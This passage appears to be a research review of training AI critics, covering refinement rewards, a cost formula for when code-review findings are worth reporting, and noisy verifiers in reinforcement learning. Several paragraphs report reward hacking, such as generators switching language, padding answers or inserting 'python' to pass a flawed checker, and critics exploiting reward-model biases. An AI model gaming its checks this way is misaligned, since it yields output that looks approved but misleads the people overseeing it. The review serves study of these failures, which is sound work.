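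| A critique of this answer | 2.78 |

The generator could have made about a third of the gain without any critique. Comparing several critiques of the same answer, as CTRL does, cancels out this shared gain. But a correct diagnosis and a false one still earn the same reward if the generator repairs the answer after each.

A critique that has misled a generator once can still help it on other attempts. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) took critiques that had made a generator abandon a right answer and reused them on its other answers to the same question. They measured how often at least one of four attempts was right. On difficult science questions, the critiques lowered that rate from 74.7% without a critique to 68.2%, but on tests of following instructions, they raised it from 72.3% to 81.6%. A refinement reward would have punished such critiques on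 the science questions and often rewarded them on the instruction tests.

Jin and colleagues therefore keep a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. Kim and colleagues go further by using a judge that reads the original answer, the critique and the revision together. It assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed the critique, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. A critic trained on the judge's score raised the writing score by 2.78, compared with 2.11 for one rewarded only for better revisions and 1.90 for one rewarded only for critiques that looked good.

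That comparison suggests that judging the critique and the revision together works better than judging either alone. But it requires checking the critic's claims again, and any model that does the checking has its own weaknesses. The judge's rankings weren't peculiar to one model, though, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same material and chose the same best critique for 89.5% of the prompts.

### Checking the revised answer

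Every refinement reward needs some way to tell whether the revision is good. Tests and known answers work for programming contests and mathematics, but as with debate, a developer who has them could use them to train the generator directly. A critic can still be worth training in that case. When Xi and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter generator directly with reinforcement learning, it reached 49.8% on MATH, while a generator that had only learned to imitate example solutions and revisions reached 58.4% with the help of a trained critic. Using a critic takes more computation per question, but the directly trained generator reached only 56.8% even when it answered each question 12 times and took the most common answer.

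For most other work, a model has to judge the revision. Xi and colleagues also trained a critic of news summaries this way, using a reward model to score the summaries before and after revision. Training cut the critic's average error in predicting those scores from 2.77 points to 0.98 on a 10-point scale. But a verdict counts as correct here if it agrees with the reward model. If the reward model gives lower scores for something harmless, such as a summary being short, the critic gets more reward for criticizing it, and the revised summary's higher score will make the criticism look correct.

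## How many false alarms should a critic's training tolerate?

Having as few false alarms as possible is a bad target, because a critic can meet it by saying nothing. The plain refinement reward ignores how serious a flaw is. It favors criticism only when an answer is more likely wrong than right, whether the flaw would delete a customer's files or misalign a heading. A better target would depend on how much harm the flaw could do and how much of the reader's time the criticism would take.

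Trębacz and colleagues describe such a target for OpenAI's code reviewer. They want findings with the highest value of

P(correct) × C − V − P(incorrect) × F

Here C is the cost a correct finding saves, V is the cost of having a person check it, and F is the damage a false alarm does. Saying nothing is worth 0, so a finding is worth reporting when its value is above 0. If p is the chance that it's correct, this means

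pC − V − (1 − p)F > 0, or p > (V + F)/(C + F)

Suppose checking a finding takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. (These numbers are made up, since OpenAI hasn't published its own.) The break-even probability then depends on how much time a correct finding saves:

| Time saved if the finding is correct | Worth reporting if its chance of being correct is above |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2.5% |
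| 1 hour | 21% |
| 15 minutes | 60% |
| 10 minutes | 75% |
| 1 minute | Never worth reporting |

The last row shows why a true nitpick can have negative value. Even if the critic is certain, the nitpick saves 1 minute and takes 5 to check. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

The formula also shows why average precision is a poor guide. Suppose a cautious critic reports 10 findings, 9 of them correct. An eager critic reports the same 10 and 20 more, 6 of them correct, so its precision is 50% instead of 90%. If each correct finding saves an hour, the eager critic saves a net 600 minutes and the cautious one 480. If each saves 15 minutes, the cautious critic saves a net 75 minutes and the eager one loses 75. The developer needs to know whether the precision of the *extra* findings, here 30%, is above the break-even point.

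The same calculation works for real results. In the experiment with planted flaws, Saunders and colleagues counted 0.96 valid criticisms per answer when labelers had the model's help and 0.62 when they didn't. The share of criticisms that were valid was 71% with help and 73% without, which implies that about two thirds of the additional criticisms were valid.

### Turning the value into a reward

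A developer could train a critic on this target by adding C − V to its reward for each correct finding and subtracting V + F for each false one. With the numbers above, a correct finding that saves an hour scores 55, a false finding scores −15, and a true nitpick that saves a minute scores −4.

C is hard to estimate because raters often disagree about how severe a flaw is. If a rater thinks a flaw would waste an hour when it would really waste 15 minutes, the critic learns to report it at 21% confidence instead of the correct 60%.

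The reward also needs a checker that recognizes false findings. Sentinel was the best at this of the code-comment checkers described earlier, but it accepted 62.3% of false comments, along with 98.7% of true ones. If it were used to assign the rewards above, a false comment would receive about 29 on average. In principle, the developer can correct for this by giving a reward of about 57.5 for each accepted comment and a penalty of about 135 for each rejected one, which restores the averages to 55 for true comments and −15 for false ones.

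But that correction assumes the checker's error rates stay fixed, and a critic in training will drift toward the false comments that the checker accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers in reinforcement learning and found that researchers had tested two corrections of this general kind, but neither against errors that the trained model can learn to exploit.

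V, the time it takes to check a finding, is also easy to underestimate. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a review that correctly named every planted issue, and those developers finished no faster than developers working from scratch. They still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. Trębacz described spending an hour on a comment that looked wrong before discovering that the reviewer was right. If V is an hour, a finding that would save an hour isn't worth reporting unless it's certain to be right.

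### What dedicated training changed in OpenAI's reviewer

Instructions alone can move a critic along the tradeoff. GPT-5 caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms when OpenAI told it to share as many findings as possible. Telling it to report only the most critical and certain problems had the opposite effect.

Training seems to have improved the tradeoff between precision and recall. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, even when GPT-5 could read the whole codebase. OpenAI trained an earlier model, GPT-5-Codex, specifically to make fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that experienced engineers tested the model by grading comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects for correctness and importance. GPT-5-Codex's comments were less likely to be incorrect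 or unimportant, so the training appears to have reduced both invented problems and nitpicks.

It is unclear how much of this came from training the model to review code. The GPT-5 in that comparison was given only the changed lines. Access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code also reduced false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues say that dedicated training helped further, but these models had also been trained to write code. The researchers also knowingly accepted "modestly reduced recall" to get fewer false alarms, so some real bugs went unreported.

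The grades are also uncertain. Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. A grader who gives up after ten minutes on a comment that takes an hour to confirm may record a true finding as a false alarm. A critic trained on such grades would learn to leave out real bugs that are hard to verify.

Letting a critic reason more can also reduce false alarms without changing the reward. OpenAI varied how much its reviewer could reason and tested it on issues that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the severe issues even with little reasoning, and more reasoning mostly improved its calibration and removed false alarms. This test can't show whether the reviewer's new findings with more reasoning were correct.

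### Critics for training and critics for people

Trębacz and colleagues argue that over-sensitivity is acceptable in a critic used as a training reward, but not in one that people read. During training nobody reads the complaints, so V is close to zero, and a false alarm removes the reward from one good answer instead of wasting an engineer's time. If V is 0 and F is 2 on the same scale, the break-even probability for an hour-long flaw falls from 21% to about 3%. A training critic can also use extra information about the task, so it relies less on guesses about what the programmer intended.

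The experiments closest to this argument use checkers that only accept or reject an answer. A checker that rejects right answers acts like a critic that invents problems, and one that accepts wrong answers acts like a critic that misses real ones. If a checker rejects a fraction a of right answers and accepts a fraction m of wrong ones, the average reward is 1 − a for a right answer and m for a wrong one. The generator can learn from the difference, J = 1 − a − m.

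Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly corrupting the test results. They ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training and this many afterwards:

| Right programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
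| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

In the two rows with J = 0.3, false rejections did less damage than false acceptances, which supports OpenAI's argument. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with a clean checker, 47.8 when the checker rejected 10% of right answers, and 46.8 when it accepted 10% of wrong ones.

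But Rad and colleagues' theory implies that this advantage can reverse. In the theory, learning speed is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When 13% of programs are right, as at the start of their runs, the generator learns about 2.3 times as fast with the checker that rejects 70% of right programs as with the one that accepts 70% of wrong ones. When half are right, it learns equally fast with either. When 90% are right, it learns about 2.6 times as fast with the checker that accepts wrong programs, because the other checker's few deserved rejections are outnumbered by undeserved ones. The experiment didn't test this, because the generator never got near 90%. If the theory holds, an over-sensitive critic suits a weak generator better than a strong one.

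Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also caution against a general rule. In their main design, the corruption affects every answer to a question at once, and swapping the two error rates leaves the learning signal essentially unchanged. They also trained a generator with AI judges that predicted test results. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the answers that passed the tests, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. The generator's score peaked at 0.704 with the smaller judge, 0.871 with the larger one and 0.900 with real tests. This fits the view that missed errors are dangerous, although each judge was tested in only one run and the judges differed in other ways.

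### Generators that learn to avoid complaints

Real critics make systematic mistakes. A critic may object to the same harmless habit every time, and a generator can learn to drop that habit. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too hard against an over-sensitive critic may become overly cautious or stylised, which would frustrate users. They don't report an experiment that shows this.

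Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately created an extreme case of false alarms. They trained two models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. An OLMo model filled its answers with repeated English words, which kept the language-detection software from recognizing them as English. Both models still got better at arithmetic, but later than they would have with a fair checker.

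False acceptances did more lasting harm in the same experiments. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began writing code-like text with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. When it instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy improved but levelled off below normal. A critic that consistently misses a particular flaw can therefore ruin a generator, whereas repeatedly raising the same unfounded complaint may mainly change how the generator writes.

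That change can still matter. If a code critic always asks for more error handling, the generator may wrap every line in checks that never run. The program would still pass its tests, but people would have to read all of it. False rejections can also lower accuracy permanently. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model learns nothing about a subject if the checker rejects every answer on it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correcting a math checker's false rejections raised the trained model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

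### What false critiques do to their readers

A checker's verdict affects only the reward, but a written critique can also mislead its readers. Most evidence on human raters is about AI help in general, not critiques. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI was unsure. Seeing the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

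Individual cases can be worse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a question that three people working alone all got right. Three others saw the AI recommend the wrong option with 80% confidence, and all three chose it, even though they took longer to decide. The researchers picked this example from among the largest effects, so it doesn't show how often this happens. If raters make such mistakes while scoring a generator's answers, training will reward the generator for wrong answers.

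Generators can be misled too. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 4 of 20 correct answers. In a further test, telling the model it had been wrong caused the changes, while critiquing its reasoning without saying so caused none. So a critic's false verdict may do more damage than the false details around it, though 20 answers is a very small sample.

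Two studies put bad critiques into the generator's training, with different results. *REFINER* (2023) replaced a perfect critic with a noisy one while training a model on math word problems, and found no significant harm as long as less than half of the feedback was corrupted. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) trained a model on critiques unrelated to the problem. That model did worse on a set of competition problems than one trained on generic critiques with no specific content. A model may still learn something useful from partly reliable feedback, but it learns the wrong thing when the feedback is consistently irrelevant.

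None of these studies compares generators trained on written critiques that differ only in precision, with recall held fixed, or generators trained on human ratings collected with such critiques. The best false alarm rate for training is therefore unknown, as it was for CriticGPT. Deng and colleagues trained their code critic with and without the extra penalty for accepting faulty programs, but they didn't train a generator with either version.
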